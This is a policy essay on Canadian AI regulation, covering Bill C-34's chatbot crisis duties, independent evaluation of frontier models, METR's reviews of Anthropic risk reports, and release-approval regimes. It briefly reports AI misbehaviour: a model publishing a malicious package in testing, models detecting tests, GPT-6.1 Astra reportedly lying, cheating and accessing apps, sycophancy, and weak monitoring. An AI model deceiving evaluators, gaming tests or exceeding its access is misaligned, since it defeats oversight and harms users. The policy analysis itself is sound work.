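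Companies that run these services would have a "duty to act responsibly", which has three main parts. They must take adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content, including material that sexually victimizes children, incitement to violence, and content that induces a child to self-harm. They must have a crisis protocol. They must also reduce the risk of certain harmful behaviours:

- posing as a human in a way likely to fool the user, or otherwise deceiving people about being an AI
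- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice on that basis
- manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people or from reality
- encouraging suicide, self-harm or serious violence

A chatbot could probably still have a human name under the first of these rules, but it could not deny being an AI when someone asked.

The crisis protocol applies to users of any age. When someone expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the person to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill doesn't specify whether the conversation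 may resume afterwards, and a person in crisis may take a sudden cut-off badly.

Any such protocol will produce many false alarms. At OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, a detector that catches 95% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would correctly interrupt about 1,425 people in every million users and wrongly interrupt about 5,000. Showing those 5,000 people a helpline number they don't need would do little harm, but reporting them all to the police would do a great deal.

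The bill sensibly treats the two responses differently. The new regulator would have to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about a threat to someone's life, but notification would remain voluntary. Within three years, the government would have to review whether to make it compulsory. If Bill C-34 had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI could still have made the same decision about the attacker's account. The crisis protocol might have interrupted her conversations, though perhaps not if she had presented them as fiction.

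Each company would also have to publish a digital safety plan that assesses the risks, describes the safeguards, and explains how well they work and how the company measures that. The plan would have to include the company's criteria for notifying the police and a summary of its own research on harm to users. Companies could keep trade secrets out of the public version. Accredited researchers could ask the regulator to order access to the data behind a plan, which would let outsiders check some of the company's claims.

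That regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would have three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet. It could write regulations, send inspectors, order companies to comply, and impose penalties tied to worldwide revenue.

### What applies before launch

Companies could launch a chatbot without the commission's approval. The Government of Canada (2026) says that the bill will make companies responsible for "addressing harm before it occurs", but that means before a user gets hurt, which may be long after launch. A new chatbot has no users, so it would start below the threshold unless cabinet designated it. A popular companion app could therefore reach many teenagers before its company had any duties under the bill. Even then, the company's first safety plan would be due only on the date set by the regulations.

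An established service such as ChatGPT would already be over any plausible threshold when OpenAI put a new model into it, so the duties would apply to that model from its first day. The commission could also prescribe further measures by regulation, and could probably use this power to require a company to test how each new model handles crises before switching users to it. An amendment explicitly allowing this would remove the doubt, and could extend the requirement to new services aimed at children.

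There is still time for an amendment. *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that culture minister Marc Miller, who is responsible for the bill, said on December 1 that he was open to "reasonable" amendments. As of December 5, the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. DLA Piper warns that it may then take years for all the provisions to come into force.

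### Why the bill doesn't reach weapons, hacking or loss of control

Bill C-34 deals with what a chatbot communicates to its user and how it treats that user. Help with weapons comes closest to fitting one of the bill's seven kinds of harmful content, which includes training someone to commit terrorism. But the bill defines terrorism by its political, religious or ideological purpose. Instructions for making a pathogen might count if the user wanted to terrorise a population for a cause, but not if he wanted revenge on his employer. The incitement category covers only content that actively encourages violence, which instructions need not do.

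Hacking is further outside the bill's scope. Code for locking a hospital's files for ransom belongs to none of the seven kinds. Loss of control is even further outside it. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, it harmed strangers who had never opened a chat window. The bill also has no rules on internal deployment or the theft of model weights.

The commission could add new types of harmful behaviour by regulation, which in theory might include helping with cyberattacks. That would extend an online safety law well beyond its purpose, and the law would still not cover models used outside public chatbots. The text introduced in June contains no transparency measures for frontier models like those in California and New York, although Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, writes that the bill includes them. A digital safety plan covers harm to users, so a company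 could write a complete one without mentioning whether its model can help make a weapon.

### Objections to the bill

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects that the bill leaves too much undecided. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) counts dozens of key issues that MPs would leave to later regulations. The commission's list of regulation-making powers has 31 entries, and cabinet has more.

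| Subject | Settled in the bill | Left to cabinet, the commission or a later review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Public chatbots that can simulate a relationship | The number of users; which special-purpose systems are exempt |
| Crisis protocol | Interrupt, then direct the user to a human service | Any further measures |
| Harmful behaviour | Four types | Further types, and specific measures |
| Child-friendly design | A duty to build in the required features | The entire list of features |
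| Contacting the police | A duty on the commission to write guidelines | When to call, and whether calling should be compulsory |
| Digital safety plan | Most of its contents | The deadline and the period it covers |

The government replies in *Bill C 34 the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) that technology changes quickly and an expert regulator can keep up with it better. One MP claimed in debate that settling everything would take a 1,500-page bill, which Geist finds implausible. The government is right about technical details, which a regulator should be able to change, just as it should be able to change a compute threshold. Its argument is weaker for the user threshold, which determines whether the law applies to a company. Parliament could set a maximum for that threshold and let cabinet lower it.

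The bill's chatbot section lacks two provisions that its social media section has, and this omission is harder to defend. The first lists what the commission must consider in judging whether measures against harmful content are adequate, such as their effectiveness and the company's size. The second states that companies needn't limit users' expression unreasonably. Without these provisions, a company would have little idea what "adequate" meant, and might well make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with a grieving parent or a novelist.

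OpenMedia, a digital rights group, is mainly concerned about privacy and expression. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler reports that the group asked MPs to make the commission more independent, build protection of rights into the safety plans, and rethink the age checks. The checks come mostly from the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which doesn't apply to chatbots. Some adults who look close to 16 online would have to show identification or scan their faces. Laidlaw suggested delaying the ban until the commission can review safety plans and exempt the safer services, which would reduce the number of checks.

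Miller believes the bill already protects expression adequately, but its Charter questions will probably end up in court. The bill requires companies to destroy the personal information they collect for age checks. Those checks could still spread to chatbots, because a company can't give children a different version without knowing which users are children. Giving everyone the safer version by default would avoid age checks for many features, and the crisis protocol already works this way.

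The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that companies will increasingly monitor conversations and disclose them to the police. The bill states that companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt a person in crisis unless something assesses the conversation. A company worried about lawsuits may also report more than the guidelines suggest. The commission would at least have to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing the guidelines.

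AI safety advocates mostly want the bill to do more. Tessari L'Allié called it a good first step, and Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in B.C., told rdnewsNOW that Ottawa needs to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. The rule on manipulation covers only techniques that foster an emotional attachment, so a chatbot that agreed with a user's delusions might not break it. The commission could add sycophancy to the list of harmful behaviours, but would first need a way to measure it.

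### Trials before a chatbot reaches children

Tegmark's proposal for "quick clinical trials" would add the condition for release that the bill lacks. Researchers would randomly give some teenagers the new chatbot and leave the others with whatever they already used. After perhaps eight weeks, they would compare the groups' loneliness, sleep, time with friends, dependence on the chatbot, and thoughts of suicide. The trial would need consent from families, approval from an ethics board, and clinicians ready to step in. Having clinicians on watch would make the trial less realistic, since a lonely teenager using the chatbot at 2 a.m. normally has no such supervision.

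The number of participants a study needs depends on how rare the harm is. Like the earlier calculation for weapons studies, the table assumes an 80% chance of detecting an increase. The first two effects are invented. The starting rate in the third is roughly the suicide rate among older teenagers in Canada.

| Harm | Increase to detect | Teenagers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on a loneliness scale | One-fifth of a standard deviation | About 310 |
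| Suicidal thoughts during the trial | From 10% to 12% | About 3,000 |
| Death by suicide within a year | From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 185,000 |

A company could run the first trial in a few months and, with some difficulty, could do the same with the second. The third would take a full year and about 370,000 teenagers, a large share of all those in Canada. A regulator could therefore learn from a quick trial whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier or more dependent, but almost nothing about whether it doubles their risk of suicide.

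Companies replace their models so often that a year-long trial would also finish too late, and ordinary model updates need a cheaper test. Canada could reasonably require a trial of several hundred teenagers when a company first offers a chatbot to minors, and again when it adds a feature likely to change how they relate to the chatbot, such as a romantic persona or long-term memory.

Simulated conversations could test how a chatbot responds to teenagers in crisis. Clinicians would write profiles of teenagers in different kinds of trouble, and actors or other AI models would play them over hundreds of messages. Some would reveal their distress only gradually, and others would claim they were asking for a story. The clinicians would then grade whether the chatbot interrupted at the right point, gave a working local helpline number, and avoided encouraging harm. No child would be at risk, and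 a company could run thousands of these conversations in a few days. However, simulated teenagers may behave quite differently from real ones, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

A model could pass a large test and still fail many people in crisis. If it had no failures in 3,000 varied conversations, a regulator could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.1% in situations like those tested. If a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a week.

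A staged release could catch some of what the simulations missed. The company would first give the new model to a small random share of its teenage users, then use the same detector to compare signs of crisis in that group and the rest. It would decide beforehand how large an increase in those signs would stop the release. A large service could compare more teenagers than any clinical trial could. A staged release also exposes fewer children than giving them all the update at once, and teaches the company more, though it is open to the objection that it experiments on children. The comparison would still miss most deaths, because a company usually doesn't learn why someone stopped logging in.

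For any chatbot open to minors, the minimum could reasonably require a company to pass the simulated crisis test before release and then release the model in stages. The commission would write the test scenarios and keep them secret. They should include a user who returns with a second account after a ban, because OpenAI's system missed such a user.

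## Independent checks, and who would carry them out for Canada

Developers supply nearly all the evidence that a regulator would need to apply the requirements for testing and safeguards. Their staff run the tests, choose which results to report and write the conclusions, often with a release date approaching. They are more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from accurate results than to fabricate results, which is probably rare. An outsider can often spot conclusions that the results don't support.

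### Four ways to check a developer's evidence

A developer can set out its reasons for a release in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough to release in a particular way. An outsider can read the safety case, repeat its most important tests, run new ones, and inspect the developer's records. The times in the table are rough estimates for one frontier model.

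| Method | Access | Time | Expertise | What a developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the safety case | The unredacted text and the data behind it | 2 to 4 weeks | People who could have written it, including biologists and security specialists | Tests and model versions it left out |
| Repeat key tests | The exact model, a version without safeguards, and the original tasks and settings | Days to weeks | Engineers used to running long agent tasks | Differences between the tested model and the released one |
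| Run new tests | The same models, with the evaluator's tasks kept secret | 1 to 3 weeks, after months of preparation | Specialists who can design tasks | Abilities that appear only with more time or computing than it allows |
| Inspect records | Training logs, monitoring alerts, incident reports and private interviews | Several weeks | Investigators working with engineers | Anything that nobody wrote down or that someone deleted |

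Reading a developer's safety case is the cheapest check, and it catches errors of reasoning. If the developer argues that its model is safe to sell because a filter blocks questions about weapons, a reviewer would ask which subjects the filter covers, how long experts spent attacking it, and whether customers will get the same filter. But a well-written safety case can omit a test that went badly, and the reviewer would not be able to tell from reading it.

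Repeating tests catches false or lucky results, provided the reviewer chooses which ones to repeat. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1. If a developer reported that many scores and 10 were false, a reviewer who repeated 30 at random would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one score were false, the chance would be 14%. Random checks are good at catching widespread inflation, but a reviewer should always repeat the few results that decide whether a model crosses a limit.

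The reviewer also needs to know that customers will get the model that passed. A developer can compute a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights file, and the code changes if anyone alters even one weight. The regulator could record the hash during testing and later send an inspector to compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. This check is imperfect because companies often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the hash. The hash also doesn't cover the company's filters or standing instructions for the model, which aren't in the weights file.

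The developer could not have trained the model to pass new tests, but these take a long time to prepare. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, so an evaluator who waits for the model to arrive will start too late. If the developer hosts the model during testing, its staff could also read the evaluator's questions and train the next model on them. The evaluator's contract should forbid this, though a breach would be hard to detect.

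Inspecting records is the most intrusive check, and the only one likely to reveal what a developer left out of its safety case. For example, an inspector who read Anthropic's training records for Mythos 5 could have learned before release that the company had a version trained to accept failure when it met a legitimate barrier, but had chosen the other version. For inspections to work, the law would have to require developers to keep such records for several years.

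### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports combine these methods. For its review of Anthropic's February 11 report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy. It also used the model's system card, outside research, early results from its own unreleased tests, and its estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete. METR published its findings on March 12.

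Anthropic sent a revised version of the report during that month, and METR reviewed both versions. Outside review lets a company fix a weak argument before many people rely on it, but reviewers who help improve a document may become less willing to reject it. METR published both reviews and explained how they differed, and a Canadian rule could require reviewers to do the same.

METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this claim, though the risk may still have been very low. But the model had been on sale since February, and no law required Anthropic to act on the finding.

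In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It found that Anthropic's report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

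A regulator needs to know why METR agreed with the "low" rating, because that agreement might not apply to the next model. A safety case that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes. Developers should have to state which parts of the argument their conclusion depends on, and an outsider should check those parts again when they change.

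METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that the company left out of the public report. A Canadian official who relied on that report would have judged the monitoring too favourably. Some of the withheld details may need to stay secret, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. Letting the regulator and its evaluators read the full report in confidence would solve this problem.

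### Protecting staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators often learn the most from employees, who know which tests went badly and which results their colleagues argued about. Employees might stop sharing this information if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

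Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have good reasons to stop an employee from passing on details of an unreleased product or an unfixed security flaw, even to a trusted evaluator. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what is allowed.

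Existing law leaves gaps in protection for workers who report dangerous AI models. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people they may tell. Canada's Criminal Code bars employers from punishing workers who report an offence to law enforcement. Releasing an untested model isn't an offence in Canada, so that provision probably wouldn't protect a worker who reported it.

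A Canadian law could let employees discuss anything relevant to a safety case with the regulator or an evaluator it has approved, whatever their contracts say. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and the law would not protect employees who gave the same information to a competitor or a newspaper. Evaluators should choose whom to interview, and managers and company lawyers should not be in the room. If an employee lost their job soon afterwards, the employer would have to prove that the conversation was not the reason.

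Canada could enforce all of this for a researcher in Toronto, but it has little power over an employment dispute in San Francisco. It could still refuse to accept a safety case unless the developer had allowed private interviews and promised in writing not to punish anyone for taking part.

### Government testing rests on consent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and has carried out more than 40 evaluations. Anyone can download and test open-weight models without permission, so the Canadian AI Safety Institute could test them today, but only after the weights were public.

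The UK AI Security Institute has published much of the most useful government testing, including the cyber ranges and the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, but it too needs developers' cooperation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

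The interruption was short. By October 11, the administration had withdrawn its request that developers hold back new models from Britain, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since published results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Even so, a request from Washington had alone put AISI's access to new models in doubt, although the British government had spent three years building it into one of the best testing bodies in the world.

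The US government's voluntary hacking tests are hard for anyone else to use, because the White House finalised them in August without disclosing the measures or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The administration later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite reaching an agreement in September after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

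A government can reasonably keep its test tasks confidential while publishing its methods and pass marks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". That objection applies to secret government tests as well as to a company's own tests.

### What Canada can do now

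The Canadian AI Safety Institute started in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. It is an office within the federal industry department and funds research in two ways, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research runs grants for outside researchers, which had funded ten small projects and two larger ones by the end of 2025. The National Research Council works on projects chosen by the government, and there were 13 of these.

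Most of the examples in the briefing have little to do with checking a frontier model before release. They include detecting deepfakes, making industrial robots safer, keeping fake evidence out of the courts and reducing bias against dialects. Work on autonomous agents and new benchmarks is closer to what a regulator would need. The government set out to create a research institute, and this is a sensible portfolio for one.

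The institute has some experience of testing with other countries. It contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to evaluations led by Singapore and Britain, and helped publish joint results at the Paris summit in February 2025. Safeguards that work well in English may work less well in other languages, so multilingual testing could become a Canadian speciality. Few other governments have as much reason to find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Quebec French or Inuktitut. The institute also has a $1 million partnership with AISI, but it funds alignment research and doesn't give Canada access to British test results.

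The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes its work as research, joint testing and guidance. Its agreement with Cohere covers research and testing, and gives it a cooperative Canadian partner. But the models most likely to cross a weapons or hacking limit come from American and Chinese companies, and Parliament has given the institute no power to demand a model, a test result or an interview from any of them.

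The additional $50 million that Solomon announced in 2026 doubles the institute's original funding but doesn't change its powers. The institute is also awkwardly placed to become a regulator because it belongs to a department whose job includes promoting the AI industry, under a strategy that aims to raise AI adoption to 60%. Ministers might not welcome a finding that delayed a popular product. A separate agency, or at least a testing head whom the minister couldn't easily dismiss, would be more credible.

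The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which helps defend government networks, has access to Claude Mythos, a model that the public can't use. A few federal specialists can learn how well it finds flaws in Canadian systems, and they could help the institute design hacking tests. But using a finished model is very different from auditing its developer. This access doesn't include the training records, and the centre has it because Anthropic agreed.

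The government also plans a Canadian AI certification. A certificate could help a clinic or school board that has nobody to read a test report. A certificate for a frontier model would need to list the version, the tests and the date, because the company might replace the model within weeks. Even then, buyers could easily mistake a federal seal for a guarantee of safety, which no evaluator can give.

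On October 2, Carney launched the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which will advise on safety as well as adoption and national champions. It has 12 members plus one ex officio, including Bengio. Ministers remain accountable for decisions, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the council can't order a test either.

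### Four routes to independent testing

Canada could build its own testing body, approve private evaluators, use its allies' results, or share the work through a new international board. These options differ mainly in who controls access to the model and how much of the evidence Canadian officials would see.

| Route | Who controls access | What Canada would see | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
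| Canadian testing body | Canada, if a law makes access a condition of release | All the evidence it asks for | Reading safety cases soon; difficult tests in a year or two |
| Accredited private evaluators | Canada, on the same condition | The evaluators' full reports | Within a year for the few qualified groups |
| Allies' results | The developer and the allied government | Whatever they agree to share | Now, for published results |
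| Technology Stability Board | Its member governments, under rules they have yet to write | Unknown | Probably years away |

#### Building capacity in Canada

A Canadian testing body would give the government the most control, and it might cost less than expected. If a review takes six specialists four weeks and developers release 30 covered models a year, the body would need 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time staff. At $300,000 each for salary and overhead, they would cost just under $5 million a year. Running 300 long agent tasks per model would add about US$1.5 million a year if each task cost US$168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British range.

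These invented workloads leave out laboratory studies and the months spent designing tests. The British institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly twelve times the Canadian institute's original annual funding. But by this arithmetic, a country with Canada's budget can probably afford to read safety cases and repeat the main tests. Hiring will probably be harder, because people who can do this work could earn several times as much at the companies they would be checking.

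#### Accrediting private evaluators

Accreditation would let Canada use evaluators that already have the skills. The regulator would set standards for their competence, security and independence, inspect their work, and revoke the accreditation of those that did it badly. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on Carney's council, has long argued for a more ambitious system, in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies.

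The usual weakness of private auditing is that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in Gujarat, India. Under the ordinary system, pollution auditors there often reported that factories were just within the legal limit when their emissions were above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

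Canada could copy this fairly closely. Developers would pay a fee to the regulator, which would assign the evaluator and occasionally send a second team to repeat the work. Random assignment would make little difference at first because so few groups are qualified, and a group that works for several developers would still want to stay on good terms with them. The regulator should at least stop developers from rejecting an evaluator because of its past findings.

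#### Relying on allies

Using allies' results would save money and spare developers from repeating the same tests for every government. Canada is too small to insist on duplicating everything that AISI does well. But allies' results can arrive too late, as AISI's alignment results for GPT-6 Astra came out only after the model's release.

Canada could get some of its allies' findings earlier by requiring developers to submit any government test report they had received, along with their reply. This wouldn't need a treaty, because the developer already has the report. It wouldn't work if an ally classified its findings, as the United States might for hacking, or hadn't tested the model. September's dispute between Washington and London is a good reason not to make these reports the only source of evidence.

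#### The Technology Stability Board

In mid-September, Carney backed creating an international body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Solomon raised the idea with G7 ministers on September 22 and said the new body would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and the money for Bengio's research, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

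Carney knows the financial model well because he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. Governments created the board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their regulators. It agrees on standards and reviews how well members apply them, but its decisions aren't legally binding, and it leaves bank inspections to national regulators. A close copy for AI would therefore not evaluate models as Solomon described, and Canada would still need its own regulator to apply the shared standards.

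A board that did the testing itself would be more useful and harder to create. Members would have to agree on who could see a model's weaknesses, because knowing about a flaw might help foreign spies as much as it helped Canada's defenders. The American government would also have to let an international body examine its companies' unreleased models, only months after it hesitated to let Britain do so.

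The proposal has some influential support. In September, Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, called for more government testing before launch and an agreed way for regulators to test and intervene in self-improving models (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). In November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, 2026, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*). He discussed cooperation with President Xi Jinping that week, but the Canadian summary of the meeting named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*).

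Canada shouldn't wait for the board. The most practical arrangement is a small public team that reads every safety case and repeats the decisive tests, with accredited evaluators doing most of the specialised work. Canada could do less testing when allies' results arrive in time. If the board is created, the same Canadian team could take part in it.

### Checking through the chips

These evaluators might not know about a model that a developer had not declared. Aguirre told the House of Commons ethics committee that the specialised chips used for AI offer a way to check, because essentially one company makes them, using machines from one company and designs from a handful. He said the chips have security features that could verify how much people use them and for what. At the same hearing, Krueger suggested tracking where the chips are and allowing them to run only approved types of AI, though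 he would prefer to end their production.

The simplest version of this would help with the first stage of the two-stage trigger, where developers declare their training compute. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about 29 days on 10,000 chips. A data centre's billing and electricity records should show a job of that size. If a developer declared a tenth of the threshold but had rented 10,000 chips for a month, an inspector would have good reason to ask what the chips were used for.

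Canada could require such records from large data centres on its soil, but most frontier training happens elsewhere, so it would need other countries' help to see the rest. A developer could also split the work among several sites, or distil a capable model with much less computing. Chip records can show that a large model probably exists, but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

Aguirre's more ambitious version would let an authority verify or shut down computing through the hardware itself. He compared it to disabling a stolen phone. But whoever held the off-switch could disable a hospital's system as well as a rogue model. Governments would have to agree on who controls it before they could rely on it, and a Canadian law on releases can't settle that.

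### The chicken-and-egg problem

Aguirre described a chicken-and-egg problem in which evaluators have no customers without a legal requirement, and legislators find it daunting to regulate so many uses of AI. If each group waits for the other, there will be neither evaluators nor a law.

He is partly right. Britain built AISI, and METR built its expertise, without a law requiring developers to use either, so capacity can grow from public money and donations. But this funding has produced only a few strong groups. The EU's Code of Practice makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. A firm considering hiring ten biosecurity specialists would want to know that it will have work for them next year.

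A law can give evaluators time to prepare by introducing the duties in stages, with dates fixed in advance. Developers could submit unredacted safety cases and keep their records from the start, since only a small team is needed to read them. Independent repetition of the key tests could follow a year later, and full outside evaluation a year after that. Evaluators would then know when they needed to have staff and test environments ready. Parliament should let the regulator postpone a stage only if it publishes its reasons, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to argue every year that the evaluators weren't ready.

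The government could also become the first customer for independent evaluations without waiting for Parliament. It already buys AI for its departments, and could require an independent evaluator it chooses to evaluate any frontier model they use. A developer that found this too much trouble could decline the contract, so the rule wouldn't protect Canadians from models the government didn't buy. But it would give evaluators paid work in Canada now, and show officials which parts of the process take longer than they expect.

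## Making the release decision

After testing and outside review, someone has to decide whether to release the model. In California the developer decides alone, while in China companies wait for the authorities to approve the release. Canada could copy either approach or choose something in between. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear or the regulator is short of staff.

### Four forms of decision

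The simplest system is publish and release, where the developer publishes its evidence and can start selling the model the same day. Under notify and wait, the developer sends its evidence to the regulator and waits a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before releasing the model. The regulator can ask questions, warn the public or go to court, but it can't refuse the release. An objection system also lets the regulator refuse, but it must object and give reasons before the period ends. Otherwise, the developer may release the model. Under a licence, the developer has to wait for approval, however long that takes.

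| Form | If the regulator does nothing | Burden of proof | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and release | The model goes on sale at once | On the government, after release | None at first; the public bears the cost of mistakes |
| Notify and wait | The model goes on sale after the fixed period | On the government, which must persuade a court | A known number of days |
| Release unless the regulator objects | The model goes on sale after the fixed period | On the developer to supply enough evidence, and on the regulator to justify an objection | A known number of days, unless the regulator objects |
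| Licence | The model stays off the market | On the developer | Open-ended, for the developer and its customers |

A waiting period is useful even without a power to refuse a release. If OpenAI had started a 30-day wait on the day it put GPT-6 Astra on sale, customers could have read AISI's alignment results before they could buy the model, and OpenAI could still have released it after the wait.

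An objection system and a licence can require exactly the same evidence, but they have different effects when the regulator is too overworked to review it. Under an objection system, developers can release models that nobody has checked, while under a licence they must wait for approval even if their models meet the requirements.

Delay is worth its cost if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B* × *t*

where Δ*p* is how much the review lowers the chance of a disaster, *L* is the loss from that disaster, *B* is the daily benefit of the new model, and *t* is the delay in days. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model is worth $5 million a day to Canadians and a disaster would cost $50 billion. A 30-day review costs $150 million, so it has to lower the chance of disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. A 300-day review has to lower it by 3 points.

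*B* should include only the improvement over models that Canadians can already use, which may be small for a minor upgrade. But Δ*p* should exclude risks that a Canadian decision can't remove, such as misuse by someone in Ohio if the model is on sale there.

### How Health Canada decides about medicines

Aguirre and Tegmark compared AI with medicines at the House of Commons ethics committee, but their comparison covers only the last step of Health Canada's process for medicines. Health Canada uses two of the four forms over the full process.

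A company first tests a new drug on tissue and animals, then applies to test it on people, according to Health Canada's *How Drugs are Reviewed in Canada*. Under the Government of Canada's *Food and Drug Regulations*, the company may supply the drug for a trial if a research ethics board approves and the minister doesn't object within 30 days. The minister can object because the trial would endanger someone or because the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risks. The company must answer questions within two days or risk rejection, according to Health Canada's *Review of your Application*.

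The company needs what amounts to a licence to sell the drug. It submits its trial results, and Health Canada approves the drug if the benefits outweigh the risks and the risks can be reduced. Health Canada's *Service Standards for Drug Submission Evaluations (Pharmaceuticals and Biologic Products)* sets a target of 300 days for a first decision on a new active substance. Health Canada's *Improving access to drugs* reports that the target for urgently needed drugs is about 180 days, but the median in 2024 was 223.

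Under the *Food and Drug Regulations*, the minister can suspend a drug's approval if new evidence or new test methods show that the drug is unsafe, or if the application contained an untrue statement of material fact. The minister can also order a recall, a reassessment or new tests, according to Health Canada's *Guide to authorities under the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act*.

### Where the comparison holds

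The most useful power to borrow is the power to object because of insufficient information. An AI regulator could then refuse a model because its biology study was too small or its testers had stopped after five hours, much as Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide in the United States without better evidence of its safety. The power to act on new test methods would also suit AI, since people often find ways to get more out of a model months after its release.

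Health Canada is also moving towards decisions that are more flexible than yes or no. The Canada Gazette's proposed *Clinical Trials Regulations* (2025) would let the minister attach conditions to a trial, such as starting with fewer participants, and suspend only part of it. A similar power already exists for COVID-19 drugs, and 9 of the 47 trials authorised that way by July 2025 had conditions. An AI regulator could likewise let a model answer questions but not run code on other people's computers.

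The proposed rules would also allow one 30-day extension for trials that are complex or involve vulnerable participants. BIOTECanada (2026), an industry group, objects that 20% to 30% of applications could face the longer review, although officials had told companies to expect only a small number. AI developers would make the same complaint, and it would be reasonable, because a company can plan more easily for a 60-day review than for a 30-day review that might double. Health Canada expects to finish the rules in spring 2027 and bring them into force a year later, according to its summary published by Clinical Trials Ontario.

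### Where it fails

A release decision should depend on whether the model stays within the limits for the harms on the minimum list. Health Canada can weigh a drug's benefits against its harms for the uses its maker claims, but a regulator can't do the same for a general-purpose model because it has no single use.

Drug trials also depend on the consent of participants, who bear most of the risk, whereas the people a pathogen would kill never agreed to be put at risk.

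Models change much faster than drugs. Health Canada aims to review many safety changes to approved drugs within 90 or 120 days. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A 300-day review would be too slow, because Canadians could download a better open-weight model long before the review ended.

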